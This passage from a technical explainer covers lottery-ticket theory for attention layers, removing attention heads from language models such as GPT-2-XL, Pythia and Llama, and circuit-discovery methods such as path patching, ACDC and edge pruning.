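$$\sqrt{d}\,\alpha\,\bigl(e^{2\eta}-1\bigr).$$

The number of tokens doesn't appear in this expression. The argument also holds when a model blocks attention between some tokens, so it applies both to encoders like BERT and to language models that use only earlier words.

### How wide the heads must be

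Combining these steps gives the theorem. Take a target layer with $H$ heads whose input and output vectors both have $d$ numbers, and whose matrices never lengthen a vector. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, some mask brings the source within $\varepsilon$ of the target at every position, provided that

$$n_K\ge C\,d\,\log\frac{8H\alpha^3d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon},\qquad n_V\ge C\,d\,\log\frac{2H\alpha\, d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}.$$

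Here $n_K$ is the width of the source's queries and keys, $n_V$ is the width of its values, and $C$ is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The proof also requires $\alpha$ to be at least $\sqrt d$.

A smaller error requires only a slightly wider head, because $\varepsilon$ is inside the logarithm. But $d$ is also outside it, so the required head width is greater than the width of the whole model unless $C$ is tiny. Real heads are much narrower. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer, each 64 wide. With $d=768$, $H=12$, $\alpha=\sqrt{768}$ and an error of 0.01, the first formula gives a width of about 22,000 times $C$. If $C$ were 1, each source head would be about 350 times as wide as GPT-2's.

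The resulting ticket is also large. Step 1 removes almost all the key weights. If step 2 keeps about half the query weights, roughly a quarter of the weights in the two matrices survive. With $C=1$, that is about 8.6 million weights. The query and key matrices of one GPT-2 small head have about 98,000 in total, so the ticket would be nearly 90 times as large as the part it copies. Malach and colleagues proved that their tickets for fully connected networks have only a constant factor more weights than the target, but they needed a far wider source network.

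The theorem shows that this width is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Narrower heads may also contain good tickets, but the theorem wouldn't be the reason.

### Tests on a toy head and on GPT-2

Otsuka and colleagues first tested the theorem on a very small problem. The input was a series of points moving around a circle at constant speed, and the model had to estimate the speed. They trained a single attention head with two-number inputs as the target. Then they generated 100 random source heads and used an optimisation program to solve the subset-sum problems. For a source head of width $n$, the average error closely followed

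$$\varepsilon = 0.8\,e^{-0.06n}.$$

The error halves with every 12 or so extra coordinates, as expected from the theorem. But even for inputs of only two numbers, reaching an error of 0.01 takes a width of about 73. If the required width grows in proportion to the input size, as it does in the bound, a head with 768-number inputs would need about 4,400 extra coordinates for each halving.

The error stayed bounded as sequences got longer, and wider heads lowered the bound. In stacks of several transformer blocks, the error rose with each block but still fell exponentially with width, at about the same rate.

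This toy experiment needed a finished target to copy. Someone who wants a new model has no such target and has to search for a mask using the training data. Otsuka and colleagues did that in a second experiment, running edge-popup on GPT-2 models of three sizes with random weights. They kept 30% of the weights, used WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) as the training text, and repeated each run with three seeds.

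The proof suggested making query and key weights larger than usual by a factor of $n^{1/4}$, which is about 2.8 for heads of width 64. This lowered the tickets' loss and brought them closer to trained models. In all three models the best factor was near 2.8, and larger factors raised the loss again.

This is a useful practical finding, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. The heads are far narrower than the bound requires, and the other weights started from GPT-2's usual distribution, not the one in the proof. The predicted factor was also about 2.8 for every model, so the experiment didn't test whether the best factor changes with head width.

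The scaling may help for a simpler reason. Edge-popup can't enlarge a weight, so it has trouble making attention selective if the scores start too small. Assuming that each number in the input has a typical size of 1, a typical score in GPT-2 small with a random 30% of the usual starting weights would be about 0.09 away from zero, so the softmax would spread attention almost evenly. Multiplying both queries and keys by 2.8 makes the scores eight times as large, or about 0.7, which is enough for one token to get twice the attention of another.

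### From one layer to a whole transformer

Otsuka and colleagues extended their theorem to complete transformers by adding up the errors from block to block. The fully connected parts still need two source layers for each target layer. Each block can also magnify the errors of earlier ones, so early blocks need more accurate copies. As a result, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks.

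The extended theorem leaves out normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector to a standard size and are present in nearly every transformer in use, including GPT-2. The proof doesn't show whether normalisation would help by stopping vectors from growing or hurt by magnifying errors in short vectors.

### Finding the ticket

Even where a good mask is certain to exist, finding it may be impractical. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask for a random network. Such an algorithm could also find the best small network for any dataset, a problem thought to be intractable. Otsuka and colleagues' optimisation program worked for a head whose inputs had two numbers each. For one query-key product in GPT-2 small, it would need a target to match and would have to solve about 590,000 subset-sum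 problems.

Edge-popup is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the best mask. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) found that edge-popup was noticeably less accurate on average than ordinary training on simple two-dimensional datasets, whichever starting distribution it used.

It also needs someone to decide in advance how many weights each layer should keep. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, point out that a network with just 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million combinations of layer sparsities. Their method adds a dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list, so the number of real weights kept can differ between layers without anyone setting it.

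The test used small pictures of clothing and a network without attention. With a target of 95% sparsity, the new method scored 78.0% and edge-popup scored 60.6%. However, the new method had removed only 90% of the weights, and edge-popup scored 77.7% at that sparsity. The new method makes sparsity easier to choose, but in this comparison it didn't find clearly better tickets of the same size.

### No evidence about how many heads are needed

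We also learn little about a random network from finding a strong ticket in it, because different masks can turn the same network into a close copy of any target of the permitted size, including a useless one. Pensia and colleagues proved this explicitly for fully connected networks, where a single random network contains close copies of all the targets. The ticket's structure comes from the target or from the data used in the search.

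The theorem is even less informative about attention heads, because the source has the same number of heads as the target and each source head copies one target head. It doesn't show that a layer with 16 heads could do its work with four.

Removing whole units from a random network is also much less powerful than removing single weights. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest case, copying one ReLU unit with $d$ inputs to within an error of $\varepsilon$. If pruning can delete only whole hidden units, and their output weights are fixed, the random network needs at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ hidden units. If pruning can delete single weights, about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ are enough. Making the copy ten times as accurate therefore takes ten times as many units when pruning whole units, but only modestly more when pruning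 single weights. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* proves that structured tickets exist in random convolutional networks that are polynomially larger than the target.

Ferré and colleagues don't study attention, but pruning whole heads probably has a similar limit. A layer with 12 random heads has only 4,096 possible head masks, and none of them changes where a remaining head attends for a given input. A head mask can work well in a trained model because training has already made the heads useful.

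## Removing heads from decoder language models

The 2019 experiments removed heads from translation models and BERT. Most current chatbots run on decoder language models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) that one such model, OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, predicts Wikipedia text slightly better after 729 of its 1,200 attention heads are removed. But it also loses most of its ability to reproduce passages from its training text, so heads that look unnecessary on one test can matter a good deal on another.

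### Gates with a cap on perplexity

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro froze all the model's weights and put a gate on every head's output. Each gate has one adjustable number, $\alpha_h$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. If that value is above 0.5, the gate leaves the head's output unchanged. Otherwise, it sets the output to zero. To train the gates, they used the same trick as edge-popup and computed the gradient as if each gate multiplied its head's output by $\sigma(\alpha_h)$.

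They adjusted the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}-\log r\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma(\alpha_h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}$ are the losses of the full and gated models on the same text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of $\log r$ in the loss multiplies perplexity by $r$. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set $r=1$, which allows no rise at all. While the gated model predicts at least as well as the full one, the first term is zero and the second pushes gates shut. Shutting a gate saves at most $\lambda$, which they set to 0.0001. Once the gated model has fallen behind, shutting another gate therefore pays only if it raises perplexity by less than about 0.01%.

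They trained the gates for 1,000 steps on batches of eight passages, then used the gates from the step where the gated model did best relative to the full model. This selection rule favors gates that beat the full model, which the loss does not reward. The models might therefore work with even fewer heads than the selected gates kept.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103 passages that were not used to train the gates. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The last column gives the average perplexity over five random selections of the same number of heads.

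| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The choice of heads matters more here than in Budhraja and colleagues' random removals from BERT, but these models were not trained further after the removal. These results all come from the removal test, so the remaining heads are at best candidates for a lottery ticket.

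### The pruned models recite less

To measure recall of training text, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The full GPT-2-XL did this for 5,540 passages and the pruned one for 473, a fall of 91.5%. Recall fell by 94% with 16-token prompts and 77% with 50-token prompts. Each Pythia model started with 20,000 memorised passages. After pruning, the smaller model still reproduced 2,875 of them from 32-token prompts, and the larger one 3,500.

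Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro present the drop in recitation as a benefit because it makes the model less likely to leak private or copyrighted text. But the drop is also a loss of ability that WikiText perplexity didn't show, which matters when judging whether the model needed those heads.

The measure is strict, however, because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure. The pruned GPT-2-XL recited 8.5% of the passages, the same share expected from a model with a 92.6% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. A fairly small change in each prediction could therefore cause most of the drop.

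With 32-token prompts, Pythia-2.8B recited 4,326 passages after losing random heads and 2,875 after losing the heads the gates had shut. For Pythia-6.9B, the counts were 4,751 and 3,500. Removing the heads the gates had shut preserved the models' predictions on WikiText, but it preserved recall no better than removing random heads. The GPT-2-XL figures can't be used to check this because the paper reports identical random-removal counts for versions with 471 and 642 heads, which is probably a mistake.

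Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that the removed heads had jointly pushed the model toward the memorised continuation. In GPT-2-XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. They note that this correlation doesn't establish what caused the fall in recall.

### Redundant on one kind of text

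Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads they call "task-redundant" from GPT-2-XL, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved by 9%. Removing heads that only duplicate others should leave performance unchanged, so some of the removed heads were probably making the model's predictions on this text slightly worse.

The gates may have adapted the model to that kind of text, since they were trained on WikiText too. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training data, so such an adaptation could help GPT-2-XL more than the Pythia models, whose training data included it. The Pythia models' perplexity improved by only about 3%. That smaller improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because GPT-2-XL also lost a larger share of its heads.

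Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained a separate set of gates on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model has to use the wider context of a passage to predict its last word. With those gates, GPT-2-XL kept 642 heads and its accuracy went from 61.3% to 61.5%, compared with 20.1% for random heads. They scored each pruned model only on the benchmark used to select its heads, so it is unknown whether the 471 heads chosen on WikiText would also work on LAMBADA.

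The two benchmarks selected different heads, which might seem to show that each task needs its own. But the selection could also differ between two runs on the same task, as it did for BERT. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, measured this in Meta's Llama 3 models. They also trained gates with the model's weights frozen, but theirs could be partly open. They counted a head as helping with a task if its gate stayed at least half open despite a penalty that pushed it shut, and they repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

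| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

On syntax, more than two thirds of the heads helped in at least one of ten runs, but almost none helped in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that several different sets of heads are enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Training the gates may also cause some of the variation. Under either explanation, a single run gives only one of many possible lists of "redundant" heads.

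The wording of a prompt can change which heads a model needs. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues looked for heads that matter when the prompt gives ten worked examples but not when it gives an instruction, and for heads with the opposite pattern. They trained gates on five simple word tasks to lower accuracy with only one kind of prompt, then tested them on a sixth. In one test, gates trained to disrupt instructions cut the model's accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals from 98% to zero with an instruction, but it still scored 92% with examples. Gates trained to disrupt only the example prompts were less selective, and accuracy with an instruction fell to 21%.

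### Heads that attend to the first token

Some heads are easy to remove because their output is close to zero. A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In many language models, much of the attention goes to the first token, often a special marker that begins every text. Researchers call this an attention sink.

Suppose the toy text "Ann hurt herself" begins with such a marker, which has a value of 0 and a score of 6 when "herself" attends to it. The marker's exponential is 403, compared with 8.5 for the other three tokens together, so it takes 98% of the attention. The head then writes 0.06 into the vector for "herself" instead of 3.09, so deleting the head would change very little. Deleting the marker would be much worse, because the softmax would redistribute its attention to the other tokens and the head would write 3.09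 again. This may be why models can do without many sink heads but often work badly without the first token.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured how much attention each head gives the first token while a model answers MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing any one of the heads that gave the first token a lot of attention made almost no difference to MMLU accuracy. Most of these heads were in the deeper layers. The team then removed the 12.5% of heads that gave it the most attention, all together and without retraining. In the table, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and GovReport tests summaries of long government reports. All scores are out of 100.

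| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 27.0 → 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 30.2 → 23.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 30.0 → 23.5 |

The removed heads appear unnecessary for multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3-4B lost 54 points on mathematics without them. Sok and colleagues measured attention only at the first step of answering a multiple-choice question, and a head that is inactive there may be active in a long solution. Small errors are also more likely to build up over a long answer.

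Their ranking still did better on GSM8K than the two they compared it with, one based on the size of a head's weights and the other on both weights and inputs. It also selects very different heads from the ranking by weight size. When each removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, 11% of the heads removed by at least one ranking were removed by both, compared with about 14% expected if both had chosen heads at random.

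Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that the surviving heads in GPT-2-XL spread their attention much more widely than the full model's heads had. On memorised passages, the average entropy of attention, which is zero when a head attends to a single token, rose from 1.27 to 3.53. Part of this rise may have come from the gates shutting many sink heads, which have very low entropy. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that the removal of low-entropy heads can't be the cause, because the gates' loss doesn't include entropy. But the gates could have shut sink heads because those heads contribute so little.

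The selection of heads can't explain the whole rise in average entropy. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,200 heads added up to about 1,528. Entropy is never negative, so the 471 survivors can't have averaged more than 3.24. At least 0.29 of the rise must therefore come from a change in how the survivors attend. Selection could account for the rest.

### Retrieval heads

A head can also be inactive on most text and still be essential for some tasks. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, first released in April 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe heads that copy facts from distant parts of a long text. To find them, they hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, while the model was writing that token, the head attended most to the same token in the hidden sentence.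 Heads that copied more than 10% of the sentence on average qualified as retrieval heads. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified in each model they examined.

Wu and colleagues then masked the 20 strongest retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 7B adapted for long texts. Accuracy at finding the hidden sentence was 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when they masked 20 random heads. Without those retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluently but made up facts. A benchmark that mainly rewards fluent prediction could easily miss such damage.

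The effect on other tasks depended on whether the model had to look back at earlier text. In Mistral-7B, masking 100 retrieval heads barely changed MMLU accuracy when the model answered directly. When the model worked through GSM8K problems step by step, masking those heads reduced its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, while masking 100 random heads reduced it to 21.3%. Wu and colleagues found that without its retrieval heads, the model often ignored or misread details in the question.

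They also noticed that when a model fails to find the hidden sentence, its retrieval heads attend mostly to the first tokens of the text. A retrieval head could therefore look like a sink head on a short question with nothing to retrieve. If Sok and colleagues removed some of these retrieval heads, that would help explain the losses on mathematics and long reports.

The set of active retrieval heads changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads took part at least once. At each step, they masked the active heads and made the model generate the token again, which did far more damage than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list of the strongest. The difference is partly built into the method, which removes exactly the heads that were attending to the right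 answer at that moment. Even so, a head that rarely retrieves anything will have a low average score, so pruning by averages could remove a head that a particular sentence needs.

Limiting how far back some heads can attend can save memory without removing any heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a method that lets retrieval heads attend to the whole text and masks the other heads' connections to distant tokens.

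### When heads share keys and values

In the original transformer, each head has its own weight matrices, so an experimenter can remove all of a head's weights together. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer (*QK-Wanda*, 2026), so four query heads share each key-value head. Sharing saves memory because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

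Sharing key and value matrices among query heads makes it harder to save weights by removing heads. A group of four query heads has ten pieces of equal size: four query matrices, four blocks of the output matrix, one key matrix and one value matrix. Removing one query head deletes two of the ten. The key and value matrices have to stay as long as any query head in the group uses them, and the stored keys and values don't shrink either. If half of the query heads were removed at random, only about one group in 16 would lose all four.

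*Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) and *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) both follow this rule. Dewage and colleagues calculate that removing half the heads cuts about 8% of all weights in models with grouped-query attention and up to 16% in models without it.

Dewage and colleagues also removed heads from Llama-3-8B without retraining. Their best ranking method, a gradient score, gave a WikiText-2 perplexity of 11.1 after removing 12.5% of the heads, 17.7 after 25% and 47.9 after 50%. Other groups' figures for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the full model's perplexity is between 6 and 8. GPT-2-XL lost a larger share of its heads with no rise in perplexity, but its gates were trained to choose which heads to remove together, while Dewage and colleagues scored each head once. Li and colleagues had found a similar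 advantage for learned choices in BERT. Shared keys and values may also make heads harder to remove from newer models, but nobody has tested this by comparing models that differ only in that respect.

The ranking of heads was unreliable. When Dewage and colleagues used the same gradient score to remove heads from Mistral-7B, perplexity was 93.6 with 12.5% of the heads removed and 13.3 with 25% removed. Removing more heads should rarely help that much, so the selection at 12.5% was probably poor. They used only one random seed.

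Another option is to remove a key-value head together with all its query heads. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) tests how much removing each such group raises perplexity and deletes the groups that raise it least, in batches. It also removes feed-forward units and adjusts the remaining feed-forward weights to compensate.

Removing half of Qwen3-14B's weights this way raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.6 to 18.2, the smallest rise among the six methods the researchers compared. Accuracy on PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday physical situations, fell from 80.0% to 69.7%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.3% to 23.8%, no better than guessing among four options. Most of the removed weights were in feed-forward layers, and by the researchers' formula only about 15% of the attention groups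 were removed, so the loss of heads may have contributed little to the drop on MMLU.

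## Paths between heads in GPT-2 on a single task

A mask over heads shows which ones a model can do without, but not how the remaining heads work together. To study this, researchers look for a circuit, which consists of the heads behind one behaviour and the connections through which they pass information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit handles a single kind of sentence, and later researchers have often used it to test automatic methods of finding circuits.

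### How the model finds the right name

In the indirect object identification task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and it scores the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

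A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads do roughly this. In the example, the information takes the following route:

1. At "went", previous-token heads copy in information about the word before it, "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went". Both write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
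3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and copy this signal. It changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
4. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The last two groups of heads in the circuit are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which matter mainly when the ordinary name movers are missing.

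Induction heads usually do something different, which Elhage and colleagues had described a year earlier. If a text contains "Ann Smith" and later "Ann", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it a more likely next word. It can find "Smith" because a previous-token head has marked that position as following "Ann". In Wang and colleagues' sentences, "went" follows the first "John", but repeating it after the second wouldn't help. The later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign of where "John" first appeared, though the researchers didn't work out how. A head's role on one task may therefore be only part of what it does.

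The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position rather than a name. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from a sentence with other names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the replacement outputs came from a sentence that kept the same repeated name but swapped the positions of the first two names, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John".

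### Testing one connection at a time

Deleting a head changes everything that later heads receive from it, so the damage doesn't show which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues isolated single connections with a method they called path patching. It needs a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie, so that no name is repeated. To test whether an S-inhibition head affects a name mover's query, the method works like this:

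1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the S-inhibition head its output from the second sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the query that the name mover would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded query in place, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

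Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through a third head. If the logit difference drops sharply, the direct connection matters.

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. Three heads, the name movers, directly raised the correct name's lead, and two others lowered it. The researchers then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries, and repeated the search from the heads they found. When they patched the connections from all four S-inhibition heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

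Their account covers only attention, and they left all the feed-forward layers in place. In a separate test, they removed every feed-forward layer after the first, and the model couldn't do the task.

### Three scores for the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. This left 1.1% of all head-position pairs in place.

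Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the full performance. This corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model.

Completeness measures whether the circuit has left anything out. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if someone removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compared their average logit differences $F$:

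$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

Removing random heads or a whole group of heads produced only a small gap. Removing the most damaging sets found by a search produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

Minimality measures whether every head is needed. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first. Removing the head itself then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

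Faithfulness, or how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance, is weak evidence on its own that the circuit is complete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete than to show the same of the 26-head circuit.

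### Heads that take over

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads copy the answer to the output. Other heads had begun to do the copying, and Wang and colleagues added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to "John". The negative heads also changed, and one that had been lowering the right name's lead now raised it.

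This goes further than ordinary redundancy. In the earlier example of three heads that each add 2 to a word's score, the other two still add 2 each when one is removed. In GPT-2, the remaining heads change their output. Removing only the name movers therefore makes them look almost unnecessary, and an importance score computed on the intact model would probably rank the backup heads low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

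### Searching all the connections

Path patching by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works back through the model. At each part, it replaces what each incoming connection carries, one connection at a time, with the value from an altered sentence. If the model's predictions barely change, it removes that connection permanently.

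"Barely" means that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold. This measures how far the circuit's predictions $q$ are from the full model's predictions $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the full model and the circuit make identical predictions. If the full model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" equal chances, it is log 2, or about 0.69.

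On sentences from a single template, one ACDC run took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit. With a lower threshold and a more detailed map of the model, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections. This time it found the negative name movers, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't included. Their manual circuit is incomplete, so comparison with it can't show whether the extra heads are mistakes.

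ACDC also has trouble with interchangeable connections. If either of two connections is enough, it removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads, either of which was enough, where ACDC found only one.

### A learned mask over connections

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned all the choices together. Their method freezes the model's weights and puts a gate $z_{ji}$ on the connection from each part $j$ to each later part $i$. The input to part $i$ is then

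$$\sum_j \bigl[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\bigr],$$

where $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the original sentence and $\tilde y_j$ is its output on the altered one. If these are 3 and 1, a half-open gate passes on 2. Training adjusts the gates to keep the KL divergence low while closing as many as possible, with the same kind of random gate that Voita and colleagues used on whole heads. At the end, every gate becomes 0 or 1.

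The researchers used 30 templates and tested the circuits on new sentences. The table compares circuits that each leave out 96.6% of the connections. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients.

| Method | KL divergence from full model | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
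| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

At this sparsity, ACDC's circuit matches the model less well than a random choice between the two names would. Edge pruning left out 98.8% of the connections and still did as well as an ACDC circuit that left out 96.8%. The methods were much closer with only one template, so part of ACDC's earlier success probably came from how narrow the task was.

Edge pruning also works on far larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for circuits that evaluate short logical expressions. With an instruction in the prompt, the full model got 82% right and a circuit of 1,041 connections got 79%. With worked examples instead, the model got 89% and a circuit of 1,464 connections got 87%. The two circuits shared 653 connections. Nam and colleagues, however, used gates to disrupt a Llama model's use of instructions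 while leaving its use of examples almost intact, so how much of the same circuitry the two kinds of prompt use may depend on the model and the task.

### What replaces a removed part

All these scores depend on what the experimenter puts in place of a removed part. Suppose the toy head that writes 3.09 into the vector for "herself" writes 3.00 on average across many sentences. Setting its output to zero changes the vector by 3.09, but replacing it with the average changes the vector by only 0.09. If later heads rely on a value of about 3 every time, zeroing the head will do a lot of damage even though its output hardly varies from sentence to sentence.

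Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case of this, though in the hidden units of feed-forward layers. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random units did almost nothing, so by this usual control the 12 units looked important for the task. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

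Conmy and colleagues compared the two choices for whole circuits by scoring how well ACDC's results agreed with the manual circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with values from altered sentences and 0.539 with zeros. But on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the exact circuits with zeros and scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with values from other inputs.

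Wang and colleagues computed their averages over sentences with three different names. The task's own sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which the circuit itself is supposed to detect.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work which found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details, and so reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. One reply is that replacing a part's output with zeros tests whether the model needs that part at all, while replacing it with values from another sentence tests whether the model needs what the part adds about this one. The second is the better test for explaining how GPT-2 picks "Mary" over "John". But it makes the 26-head circuit incomparable with a model that has lost 118 heads, because the heads outside the circuit still contribute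 their average outputs, including information about grammar that any sentence from the same template would provide.

### More than one circuit can pass

Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks, including the names task. The circuits for a task were about equally faithful but not identical. Any two of them usually shared 50% to 70% of the connections that appeared in either. Two random masks of the size used for the names task would share only about 1%. Many connections therefore reappear reliably, while others vary with the seed, much as some of BERT's surviving heads did.

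The problem is much worse in a network small enough to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that computed it perfectly on their own. On average, each had more than 500 possible interpretations of which logical steps its units carried out. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

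These networks had no attention, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several functions at once. GPT-2 is much larger and more versatile, so these results don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer. They also counted every subnetwork that gave the right outputs, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is stricter. If a model has two routes to an answer, a complete circuit must contain both, so two circuits that look like rival explanations may each be half of the complete one.

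There is some evidence of alternatives in real language models. Yavuz gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Setting 12 hidden units to their values from the first step alone made the models prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two separate subsets of the 12 units each had this effect on their own. The test shows which units are enough to change an answer, but not which are enough to produce the right one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel routes produced the answer at the same time.

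*Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that swapping in equivalent examples or rewording the prompts can also produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether its own circuits were versions of one mechanism and found that they weren't interchangeable in function.

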